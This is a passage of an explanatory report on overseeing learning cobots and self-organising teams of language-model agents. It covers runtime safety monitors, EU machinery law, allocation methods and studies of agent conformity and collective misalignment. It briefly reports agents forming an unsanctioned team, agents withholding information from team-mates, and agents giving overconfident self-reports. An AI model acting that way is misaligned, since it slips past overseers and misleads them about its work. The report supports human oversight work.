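- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake, and 0.15 m while braking.
- With the allowances, S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance, so stopping time matters a great deal. If a worker teaches the robot to carry a heavier part and stopping then takes 0.5 s and 0.25 m, the minimum distance rises to 1.51 m, and a system still set to 1.09 m would react too late.

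Engineers can avoid this by fixing the worst case in advance. If a separate safety system limits the robot to a speed of 1 m/s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and a stopping distance of 0.15 m, the robot has to carry heavy parts more slowly, and a distance of 1.09 m remains enough. The calculation holds even for lessons nobody has thought of yet, as long as the part doesn't stick out further than the allowances cover. However, the worker can't approach the robot while it is moving, which rules out the direct handovers that make many cobots useful.

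### Rules that hold whatever the robot has learned

Both protections are runtime monitors, separate mechanisms that check behaviour during operation and block or stop whatever breaks a fixed rule. They work without anyone having to predict what the policy will do, which is a great advantage because people predict it poorly. Universal Robots' arms, for example, have configurable limits on speed, force, momentum, tool orientation and stopping distance, and up to eight virtual planes that mark off the permitted workspace. Two independent channels check each other, so a single fault can't disable a safety function.

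John Rushby proposed a more ambitious version in 2007 and called it "just-in-time certification". Eder and colleagues explain that if a system's behaviour were fixed in advance, an assessor would compare it with a list of safety requirements. If a computer can make that comparison, it can do so while the system is running. Engineers write the requirements as a formal model and derive a monitor from it, which continuously checks the system's behaviour and prevents violations. The monitor only has to check what the robot is doing now, rather than everything it could do. Part of the certification still takes place beforehand, because someone has to establish that the requirements are right and that the monitor enforces them.

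A monitor can only enforce rules that it has been given, however, and some hazards arrive with the task.

| What could go wrong | Can limits set before the lesson catch it? |
|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast or leaves its area | Yes, with limits on speed and workspace |
| The arm pushes too hard | Yes for force, but pressure also depends on the tool or part |
| A sharp tool points at the worker | Only if someone has set a suitable limit for that tool |
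| The robot picks up the wrong part | Only if a measured property, such as weight, gives it away |
| The robot does the right steps in the wrong order | Only if someone has written a rule about the order |

Suppose the robot at the plastics business opens a curing chamber while the ultraviolet lamp inside is still on. Each movement may be slow, gentle and inside the permitted area. A rule that the chamber must stay shut while the lamp is on would prevent exposure to the light, but whoever set up the robot to tend printers had no reason to write one. In this case, a switch that turns off the lamp when the chamber door opens would be simpler, and it would work no matter who or what opened the door.

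The CSI:Cobot project, a collaboration between the universities of Sheffield and York, developed monitors for particular tasks. In 2021, Mario Gleirscher and colleagues reported a method that starts with a description of a manufacturing process and an analysis of its risks. Software then generates possible safety controllers, selects one and verifies it mathematically. The team tested the controller in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the work cell. The controller could detect hazards, bring the process to a safe state and, in some circumstances, resume the work. This is good evidence that engineers can build a verified monitor for a process they know. For a task that a worker has just demonstrated, someone would first have to describe the process and analyse its risks.

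### Building safety into the lesson

Eder and colleagues also suggest restricting what the robot can learn. A planning program could discard any policy that breaks a safety constraint, although extra constraints make learning harder. A robot that learns by trial and error could favour actions that meet the safety requirements. They base this idea on a system by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a human teacher directs the robot's attention to a particular object. Such guidance reduced failed attempts, but Eder and colleagues only proposed using it to enforce safety.

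The robot could also learn in simulation and transfer only the results that pass a safety check. This protects the teacher during the lesson, but the simulation has to represent both people and machines accurately. In the virtual system that Eder and colleagues reviewed, developers would have had to model each person separately and repeat the learning for each model. A policy that passed the check with a simulated worker might still surprise a real one who is tired or left-handed.

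*Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots* (Vecellio Segate and Daly, 2023) goes much further and proposes that robots enforce workplace safety rules on themselves and on the people around them. It argues that this may be safer and cheaper than leaving enforcement to people. A robot that understood the situation could respond to hazards that no fixed limit covers, such as the open curing chamber. But a monitor is useful mainly because it is separate from the policy and need not share its mistakes. If the robot learned its safety rules in the same way as its tasks, people would have two hard-to-predict systems to worry about instead of one.

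### What European law requires from 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to assess, before selling it, the hazards that can be foreseen from the way its behaviour is intended to evolve. The maker of a teachable cobot therefore has to consider the lessons customers are likely to give it, but not every possible lesson. If several machines work together as a single whole, the assessment must also cover the risks of their interactions.

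The control system must keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.

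Some of the requirements directly address the overseer's needs. Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. Designers must also try to avoid monitoring that demands long periods of concentration. Avoiding it would help an overseer keep the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require.

Engineers can use virtual planes to keep a robot within its movement space, but a "defined task" is harder to specify when the customer chooses the task later. The regulation's list of definitions includes neither "task" nor "self-evolving behaviour". If a manufacturer defines the task as tending 3D printers, curing the parts may fall outside it. A definition such as "handling objects of up to five kilograms" would allow almost any lesson, so it would offer little protection.

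A new lesson also won't necessarily count as a "substantial modification" of the robot. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A manufacturer that sells a robot as teachable has planned for teaching, so ordinary lessons probably won't meet the first condition, even when they introduce a hazard.

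The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that six categories of product need assessment by an independent body, including safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. A learned policy that only chooses a robot arm's movements, while a conventional monitor keeps people safe, seems to fall outside that category. This gives manufacturers an incentive to keep machine learning out of the safety system, where it would be hardest to verify.

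Machinery was also due to come under the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, which would have subjected some robots to two overlapping sets of rules. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's product list, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight. Eurogip concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

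These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products take effect. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. Unless the Commission acts early, a learning cobot sold in 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing clauses on self-evolving behaviour but not the additions.

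### How often do cobots injure people?

There appears to be no sound accident rate for cobots. EU-OSHA describes many ways they could hurt someone, from crushing to flying objects, but gives no accident figures. Universal Robots reports selling more than 100,000 cobots but doesn't say how many injuries they have caused. A meaningful rate would require the number of injuries and the hours people spent within reach of the robots. The closest figure in EU-OSHA's overview comes from a 2024 European survey, in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at work.

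Even a reassuring rate would be of little use in judging robots that learn on the job. EU-OSHA cites the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, as finding that a large proportion of today's cobots share a space with people but perform their tasks independently or in turn. A good record for an arm that tightens the same screws every day is weak evidence that an arm that learned a new job last week is safe.

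## How do machines choose their team-mates?

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess how machines will affect each other, but they can hardly do so if nobody knows in advance which machines will work together. In pool-picked and self-recruited teams, software decides this at run time. It may run an auction, compare possible groups, adapt to whichever partners are present, or have a language model recruit the members. The best point for the overseer to intervene differs between these methods.

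### Auctions

Auctions among machines go back to the contract net, a method for sharing out tasks among computers on a network. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, demonstrated it on a network of sensors. It works in four steps:

1. A computer with a task to hand out, known as the manager, announces the task, what a bidder must be able to do, and a deadline.
2. The other computers compare the announcement with their own abilities and workload, and those that are suited to the task send bids.
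3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The winner does the task and reports back. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presents the contract net as a way to organise problem solvers with no central control. Smith's earlier paper, *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving*, describes the contract net as a "mutual selection process", because the machine that announces a job chooses among the bidders, and the bidders choose which announcements to answer. The machine an overseer would have picked for a job may therefore never bid for it.

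A robot's bid is usually an estimate of what the task would cost it, such as travel time. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, sort these problems by three questions. Can a robot do several tasks at once? Does a task need several robots? Does the system only assign current tasks, or does it also plan ahead? The simplest case has one task per robot, one robot per task and no planning ahead. Suppose two robots bid these times in minutes:

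| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 |
| Robot B | 3 | 9 |

If the manager auctions task 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 2 minutes. B then has to take task 2 at 9 minutes, for a total of 11. Giving task 1 to B and task 2 to A would take only 3 + 3 = 6 minutes. The manager doesn't find this assignment because it compares bids for only one task at a time. Choosing A saves one minute on task 1 but adds six on task 2. Auctioning task 2 first would have produced the best assignment.

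A computer that has all the bids can avoid the mistake. Ten robots can divide ten tasks, one each, in 3,628,800 ways, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian method, finds the one with the lowest total bid without checking them all. But it needs every task and bid at the start, and in a warehouse new orders keep arriving.

Now suppose a pallet blocks A's route, raising A's bid for task 1 from 2 to 4. B wins task 1 with its bid of 3, and A takes task 2. The robots have swapped roles although nothing about B changed, and the total has fallen from 11 to 6 because A's position got worse. An overseer who had learned that A does task 1 would now be wrong, and she couldn't find out why by watching B.

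She can most naturally intervene between the bids and the award. Software can show her the bids and hold the award until she confirms it. If she rejects A for task 1, the job goes to B, and in this example her veto saves five minutes. But when awards come every few seconds, she will soon suffer the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Setting conditions in the announcement may be more practical, for example that only robots with a working camera may bid. Subcontracting adds a further difficulty. When she approves the first award, she doesn't know whom the winner will hire, so she would have to see those awards as well.

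### Coalitions

Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, consider tasks that no single agent can perform, or that a group performs more efficiently. A group formed for such a task is called a coalition. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members can achieve together minus the cost of working together.

Take three robots that move pallets. Working alone, A and B each move one pallet an hour and C moves two. As a pair, A and B move five. C with either of the others moves four, and all three together move six. There are five ways to divide them up:

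- All three together: 6
- A with B, and C alone: 5 + 2 = 7
- A with C, and B alone: 4 + 1 = 5
- B with C, and A alone: 4 + 1 = 5
- Each alone: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4

The software pairs A with B, but one wrong estimate for that pair is enough to make this the wrong choice. If A and B actually move only 3.5 pallets an hour together, the total is 5.5, and all three should have worked together.

The number of ways to divide agents into coalitions grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways, and an overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 322 hours, or 40 eight-hour days. A computer can still check that many, but twenty agents can be divided in about 51.7 trillion ways. A person or program must also first estimate the value of each coalition, and ten agents can form 1,023 of them. Limiting coalitions to at most three members cuts this to 175.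 Shehory and Kraus's algorithms save time by finding a good division of the agents that may not be the best one.

A person can therefore review the calculation's inputs and results, but not all the alternatives the software compares. Beforehand, she can check how the software calculates value and rule out combinations, such as two robots that together would block a fire exit. Afterwards, she can look at the chosen division and the runner-up. She needs the runner-up because rejecting a team can lead to one she likes even less. If she rejects A and B as a pair, for example, the next best option is all three robots together. If she bans A and B from sharing any team, the best remaining total is five pallets an hour. The software should show her what would replace a rejected team before she confirms the rejection.

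### Joining strangers

Auctions and coalition methods assume that the machines have agreed on a procedure. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. A replacement robot from another manufacturer might face this problem when it starts work in a warehouse.

A common approach is for the agent to work out what type of partner it has. Suppose a new robot knows two types. One usually fetches the nearest item first, and the other usually fetches the heaviest. It starts by treating them as equally likely. From past data, it expects a nearest-first partner to pick the closest item 90% of the time and a heaviest-first partner to do so 30% of the time. If the partner picks the closest item, the probability that it is nearest-first becomes:

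0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

After a second such choice, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. The new robot then starts on the far side of the room to stay out of the partner's way.

The calculation only ranks the types on the robot's list. If the partner is fetching items for whichever worker called last, and those items happen to be close by, the robot will still assign a 90% probability to the partner working nearest-first. The robot and its partner may then collide when a worker calls from the far side.

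Here a person or a dispatch program chooses the agent's partners, and a supervisor can approve or refuse the pairing at that point. But the agent's role depends on its guess about how its partner behaves, and the roster doesn't show that guess. A display that says "partner: probably nearest-first, 90%" would let a supervisor who knows the other machine correct it. Stone and colleagues proposed judging such an agent by its results across many possible partners and tasks. This is a fair test of adaptability, but a good average can hide a dangerous pairing.

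### A leader that recruits

Recruiting a language-model agent often means starting another copy of the same model with different instructions. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all the agents run on GPT-5. To diagnose a rare disease, a coordinator reads the patient's record and picks specialists from a fixed catalogue of 24 hospital departments. The default team has three specialists, which gives 2,024 possible combinations.

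For mathematics problems, the coordinator invents the specialists, which Hu and colleagues call free recruitment. The suggested titles include "invariant designer" and "edge-case auditor". A hospital manager could read all 24 department descriptions before the system handles its first case. Nobody can review invented specialists that early, but the coordinator writes a title, a role and a short description for each, which a person could read before the discussion starts. The titles are not evidence of competence, since the same model does every job.

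Hu and colleagues say their design, including the fixed catalogue, improves "controllability and auditability", but they don't report measuring either. They used the catalogue for medicine and free recruitment for mathematics, so their results don't show which way of recruiting works better. The mathematics team solved 33% of the problems, or 36% when it could consult notes from earlier problems, while a single agent solved 27%.

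They also trained a program to decide whether a medical case needed a team at all. With it, the correct disease came first on the list in 45% of cases, compared with 39% when either a single agent or a team handled every case. A single agent is sometimes the best choice, and it also leaves an overseer with less to watch.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a planning model that first designs the whole organisation, listing the responsibilities, who supervises whom and what each role needs from the others. The model must justify each role by what the team would lose without it. It then picks agent profiles from a catalogue and rewrites them to suit the job, removing irrelevant duties and invented qualifications. Somebody who approved the original profiles has therefore not approved the instructions the agents receive. But the membership is final before work starts, so that person could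 review the complete team then. Later changes affect only the tasks and how they depend on each other.

On 117 crafting problems in a simulated version of Minecraft, AutoSwarm succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 60.7% for a single agent. Agents that worked in parallel without exchanging messages succeeded 70.1% of the time, solving five fewer problems than AutoSwarm. A team that discussed each problem and voted on the answer succeeded 39.3% of the time. Li and colleagues ran each arrangement once. When they removed the supervisors' review of finished work, AutoSwarm's success rate fell to 61.5%, so much of its advantage seems to come from checking the work rather than from choosing the members.

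### A library of teams that changes with use

*EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of reusable teams. When a task arrives, one language-model program searches the library for a suitable team. If there is none, another program composes one from the available agents. A third, the Chairman, recruits some or all of the team's candidate members and divides the work among them, and it can reassign subtasks if the job gets stuck. Afterwards, other programs revise the team's list of candidates, its rules for working together and each agent's skills.

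Cao and colleagues tested this on web research, operating applications and two kinds of software work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. These are some of the scores out of 100. EvoTeam and Meta-Team, the strongest competitor, had first learned from a mixture of all the tasks:

| System | Web research (GAIA) | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 64.0 | 47.1 |
| Team that doesn't learn from experience | 72.0 | 52.1 |
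| Meta-Team | 67.0 | 55.6 |
| EvoTeam | 77.0 | 59.6 |

EvoTeam was also cheaper to run than Meta-Team on the two tasks for which Cao and colleagues compared costs. Its scoring advantage was much smaller when each system learned and worked on one benchmark at a time. EvoTeam averaged 58.9 to Meta-Team's 58.3, and Meta-Team did better on two of the six scores. A library of separate teams seems to help most when the work is varied, probably because experience from one kind of task is less likely to make a team worse at another.

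The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Choosing a team for each task added 6 points in web research and 2.5 in operating applications. The learned rules for working together added another 10 and 8.75 points, respectively. An overseer who approves only the team's membership would therefore not review how members pass work to each other, which had the larger effect in both cases.

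A human overseer could step in when the Chairman has picked the members for a task, or when a new team is about to enter the library, though by then the team has already done its first job. She would also have to check a team again after each revision, since its candidates and rules may have changed since she approved it. EvoTeam's three stages include no such step for a person, but Cao and colleagues recommend human oversight of consequential actions outside their benchmarks, and a review of learned rules and skills before they are used in a new context.

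### Agents that write their own roster

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, do without a permanent leader. They start nine language-model agents that improve machine learning programs by running experiments. Three are analysts, which propose experiments, and six carry them out. People fix these numbers and roles, but the agents begin without teams or research directions and form their own:

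1. A start-up program posts a request for discussion on a shared forum.
2. The agents propose research directions, rank them by how much they expect each to help, and criticise each other's posts.
3. Each agent votes either to continue the discussion or to end it.
4. When a majority has voted to end it, one analyst combines the proposals into a roster of teams, directions and members. This job falls to whichever participating analyst comes last in alphabetical order.
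5. The other agents read the roster the next time they become active, and start work.

If the experiments stop producing improvements, an analyst can reopen the discussion, and the agents may merge, split or close teams.

The vote decides when the discussion ends, not who joins which team. Gao and colleagues say that changes to existing teams need the support of the teams affected, and that no agent has a privileged position because the alphabetical rule is only a tiebreaker. But if all three analysts take part every time, the same one will write every roster, and it has to judge what a discussion among nine agents concluded. An overseer should probably watch that agent most closely.

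Gao and colleagues compared the system with Autoresearch, a single agent that tries one change after another. Both used the same model and the same amount of computing for experiments, but the team processed more text for its discussions. On 24 biomedical tasks, the team's programs ranked at the 74.4th percentile of public human entries on average, and the single agent's at the 66.1st. Most of the difference came from drug discovery (64.5 against 46.2), while the two tied on protein engineering. The researchers ran most of these tasks only once, and the standard errors were 6.2 and 7.4 points, so the lead is uncertain.

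A comparison on one protein-binding task is more reliable because each system ran three times from the same starting program. The team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured values, compared with 0.809 for the single agent. This difference was much larger than the variation between runs.

The third test was to improve the training of a small language model. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The team needed 34 experiments to get from 0.998 to about 0.978, and the single agent needed 65. When both then started from a program that the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. However, in longer runs from the original program, the single agent reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments and the team reached 0.9777 after 71, which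 is a tie given the noise. The team was faster, but it is less clear that it reaches a better final score.

For oversight, the most useful experiment is one that stopped the agents from regrouping. A person can approve one roster much more easily than a series of them, so it matters how much performance a fixed roster costs. On the language-model task, the results were:

| How the teams formed | Best score (lower is better) |
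|---|---|
| Set in advance, then fixed | 0.9833 |
| Agreed by the agents at the start, then fixed | 0.9806 |
| Copied from the full system's starting teams, then fixed | 0.9794 |
| Free to regroup throughout | 0.9777 |

Gao and colleagues take the last gap, 0.0017, as a sign that regrouping helps. It is slightly more than twice their estimate of the random variation between runs (0.0007). But each row is a single run, and when they ran the full system three times, it ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The second of these runs did no better than the fixed copy, so freezing a good roster may do almost no harm on this task.

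Fixing the team in advance hurt performance more on other tasks. In predicting how cells communicate, fixed teams scored 0.628 and the full system scored 0.924, where higher is better. Gao and colleagues didn't test the intermediate arrangements on this task, so the cause could be a poor initial choice of team-mates or the inability to change it.

Bigger teams weren't reliably better either. A team of fourteen didn't achieve the best result on any of the three tasks where the researchers varied team size. On a version of the protein task without a starting program, two agents reached 0.874, nine reached 0.670 and fourteen reached only 0.506. An overseer who prefers small teams because she can follow them won't necessarily sacrifice performance.

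An approval step would be fairly easy to add to AutoScientists. The roster is a written record that every agent reads, and the forum contains the arguments behind it. Software could hold each new roster until a person accepts it. The reviewer would also have time to read it. One run completed 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours, or roughly one every five minutes. If the agents reopen the discussion after ten experiments without an improvement, the reviewer would have about 50 minutes between rosters. In the published runs, the agents worked without human intervention. Gao and colleagues say that use beyond benchmarks would need safeguards they didn't evaluate, including human approval for sensitive actions.

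### Finding agents in other organisations

In the examples so far, the candidates have all belonged to one system. The sales manager's agent, however, had to find another company's translation agent before hiring it. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for this purpose in 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

Under the protocol, an operator publishes an "agent card", a structured file listing the agent's name, operator, network address, skills and login method. A coordinator finds cards at addresses it knows or by searching a registry, then picks an agent, logs in and sends the task. The chosen agent can return a result, report progress or ask for more information. It doesn't have to reveal its model, instructions or tools. In the contract net, the machine with work to assign advertises the job instead of searching for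 advertised agents.

Operators write their own cards, so a card is more like a CV than a test result. A digital signature can prove who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent translates well. A card also describes only one agent, so if the translation agent passes half the report to a cheaper service, the manager's company may never find out.

The company can allow its agents to use only cards from an approved list, which turns a self-recruited team into a pool-picked one. It can also require a person's approval before an agent first contacts a new operator, and so before any confidential figures leave the company. An operator can change the card or the agent behind it at any time, so the company needs to record which version it approved. Even then, the agent may have changed while its card stayed the same.

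### What the selection rewards

Selection methods usually optimise the result of the task, its cost, or both. Auctions minimise the cost that robots bid, and coalition methods maximise the total value of the groups. An agent in an ad hoc team adapts to improve the team's result. EvoTeam matches members to a task's needs and tries to avoid unnecessary ones, partly to reduce computing. AutoSwarm's planner takes into account the task's complexity, the expertise it needs, and the speed and quality the user wants in the answer. In AutoScientists, the agents regroup when their experiments stop improving the score.

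As their designers describe them, none of these systems uses ease of human oversight as a criterion for choosing members. AutoSwarm has supervisors and reviewers, but they are also agents. Hu and colleagues come closest because they mention auditability, but their coordinator picks departments for their medical relevance, not to make the discussion easier for a doctor to follow. A person can still limit membership from outside, but such limits have their own weaknesses and only work on a selection process that somebody set up. Nobody had set one up for the agents that formed an unsanctioned team in July 2026.

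Designers could build oversight into the selection itself without a new method. In the auction between robots A and B, suppose task 1 would take A behind a shelf where the overseer can't see it, while B would stay in view. The designers could add a two-minute penalty to any bid that takes a robot out of sight. A's bid for task 1 would rise from 2 to 4, and the robots would swap roles as they did when the pallet blocked the route. The swap happens to save time in this case, but a penalty like this would usually make the work slower or more expensive. Somebody would have to decide how many minutes keeping a robot in view is worth.

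## Does testing each agent tell us how the team will behave?

A company will probably test an agent by itself before adding it to the approved pool. Such a test can show whether the agent translates accurately or keeps to its permissions, but it reveals much less about what the agent will do once it can see what others have done. Most experiments on this question put language-model agents in simplified settings, some far removed from real work.

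### How a group comes to agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice with no right answer. At the start, half the agents support one option and half the other. A program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asks which option it supports. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt doesn't tell it to agree with anyone. The options are letters such as "k" and "z", because the models had a strong bias toward "yes" over "no".

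The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, where each agent chose about ten times, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula describes most of these results. Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option, minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent then chooses the first option is roughly:

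P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When β, called the majority force, is 0, an agent chooses at random. At high values of β, it follows even a slim majority almost every time.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing that option. This is less than the 60% who support it now, so the lead tends to shrink and the group stays divided. If β is 2, the chance is 69%, and the lead tends to grow. A small lead tends to shrink when β is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

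Full agreement requires a stronger pull. When everyone already agrees, each agent still has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option. A group of N agents will therefore contain about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is between 1 and this threshold, a group has a clear majority but can become unanimous only by an unlikely chance.

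For most models, β falls as the group gets larger, while the value needed for agreement rises. The two meet at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the needed value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When the researchers started with 150 Llama agents and split the group wherever it disagreed, it kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

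AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* quotes De Marzo as saying that all the models followed the same law. The 2025 preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception because it sometimes went against a slim majority. Anyone applying the formula to a new model should therefore measure that model first.

That measurement needs only one agent. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) points out that a tester can measure an agent's response before building any group if the agent sees only its neighbours' states, and then compares the group with what that response predicts. So a test of a single agent can sometimes forecast a group's behaviour, provided the tester shows the agent what it would see in the group. However, a measurement with a list of ten neighbours doesn't carry over to 500, because β changes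 with size.

The experiment resembles real work only where agents choose between equivalent options, such as two names for the same file. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". His team didn't test complex cooperation, in which agents must divide work or reason about each other's intentions. ScienceAlert gives a more practical example of the risk, in which coding agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

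### When the group settles on what its members would not choose

In most work, agents don't start out indifferent between the options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them on political or social questions. The formula gains one term, h, for the model's own preference:

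P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split will usually end up supporting that opinion. But the equations also have a second stable solution, in which about 94% of the agents support the opposite opinion. If enough agents start with the opposite opinion, each sees a large majority and joins it. With β = 2, this second solution exists as long as h is smaller than about 0.27, and with a stronger preference the group always returns to the preferred opinion.

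The simulations matched this closely. Fifty agents running on the model Gemma 3 27B considered two opposing views on classifying people by gender or by sex. From an even split, they always moved towards gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with the other view, nearly every run ended with that view. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents on the same model returned to renewable energy from any starting point. For Gemma, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

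The paper concludes that individually aligned agents can settle into a collectively misaligned state. It calls a group "misaligned" when the group supports the opposite of what it would support if its members had started evenly split. This need not be harmful, since the paired options include cats and dogs. The result shows that a group can reverse its members' preferences, but it does not show that agents which refuse dangerous requests alone will carry them out together.

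The researchers also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one case, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. In other cases, stubborn agents amounting to less than 10% of the group were enough. Removing a disruptive agent may therefore not undo its influence. An overseer may also have to restart the remaining agents, and testing each of them on its own could fail to reveal the problem.

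Another preprint by members of the same research team comes closer to real work because its questions have correct answers. Dolan reports that the models, when alone, judged line lengths and similar images with 100% accuracy. When the prompt said that a group had given the wrong answer, the models began to give it too, more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than of "kids" or "chatbots". A coordinator that introduces its recruits as experts could therefore make the other agents more likely to repeat the recruits' mistakes.

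### Biases that no single agent shows

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that a group can develop a preference that didn't exist before it formed, unlike the preference in the opinion experiments. They paired agents at random, asked each to pick a name from a shared list, and rewarded the pair if the names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some names won far more often than others, even when agents choosing alone showed no bias.

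This is possible because an agent with no initial preference can still react unevenly to what happens next. Suppose 50 pairs mismatch, so 50 agents have said A and 50 have said B. Agents who said A repeat it 60% of the time, and agents who said B switch to A 60% of the time. In the next round, 30 + 30 = 60 agents say A, even though a test of first choices would have shown an even split.

Group size also matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify the agents' biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to the number of agents. A tester who has checked groups of five and fifty therefore can't assume that a group of twenty will fall somewhere in between. As in De Marzo's work, "misalignment" here means a mismatch with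 the agents' own preferences, not with human values, according to City St George's, the London university that announced the findings. The experiments leave out real-world context. The researchers say a next step is to study groups of mixed models, which a coordinator may well produce when it hires from several companies.

### The same agents, organised differently

Working systems also fail in more ordinary ways. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of systems built for jobs such as programming into 14 types, which fall into three groups: flaws in the design of the system, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. Testing one agent can catch some failures in the first group, such as an agent ignoring its instructions. It can't catch an agent withholding information from its team-mates, because the agent is tested alone.

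How a team is organised can change its results even if every member stays the same. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared two ways of organising agents on four sets of questions, using four small open models. In flat teams, the agents answered separately, discussed their answers and voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and made the final decision, even when the majority disagreed. Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. With the Llama model, flat teams got 67% of the strategy questions right and hierarchical teams got 51%.

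The paper reports an average advantage of 5.26 points, but its own accuracy figures give an average of about 8, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The advantage also does not hold for every task. In AutoSwarm's Minecraft test, a team with supervisors did far better than one that discussed and voted. One study used small models to answer questions, and the other had agents carry out long sequences of actions, so neither result settles which structure an overseer should prefer.

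Muralidharan and colleagues also gave agents personas with different ages, genders, ethnic backgrounds and occupations. Accuracy fell by 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 in hierarchical ones. The agents still ran on the same model, so this is not evidence against combining models with different strengths. The researchers also interviewed the agents and found them overconfident about their team's performance, which makes agents' own reports a poor substitute for measuring it.

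Something similar holds for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the same workers and the same language model produced different results under different organising principles, and that larger models didn't always make better teams. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) suggests this is because a better model can do more with the information it receives, but the team's structure determines which information reaches it. For example, better reasoning won't help an agent take account of a fault that nobody reported to it.

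### Coordination without messages

An overseer worried about what agents might pass on to each other could stop them from exchanging messages. SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, shows why this may not be enough. It placed 200 identical agents on a map with raw materials such as chitin and algae, and asked them to build devices that would protect the environment from drought, pollution and storms. Nobody assigned roles. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes four versions of the experiment:

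| Version | What the agents could do |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Talk, teach, trade, leave notes and edit each other's programs |
| No communication | Observe devices that others had built, and copy their programs |
| No explicit culture | See only physical changes, such as a new machine or fewer materials |
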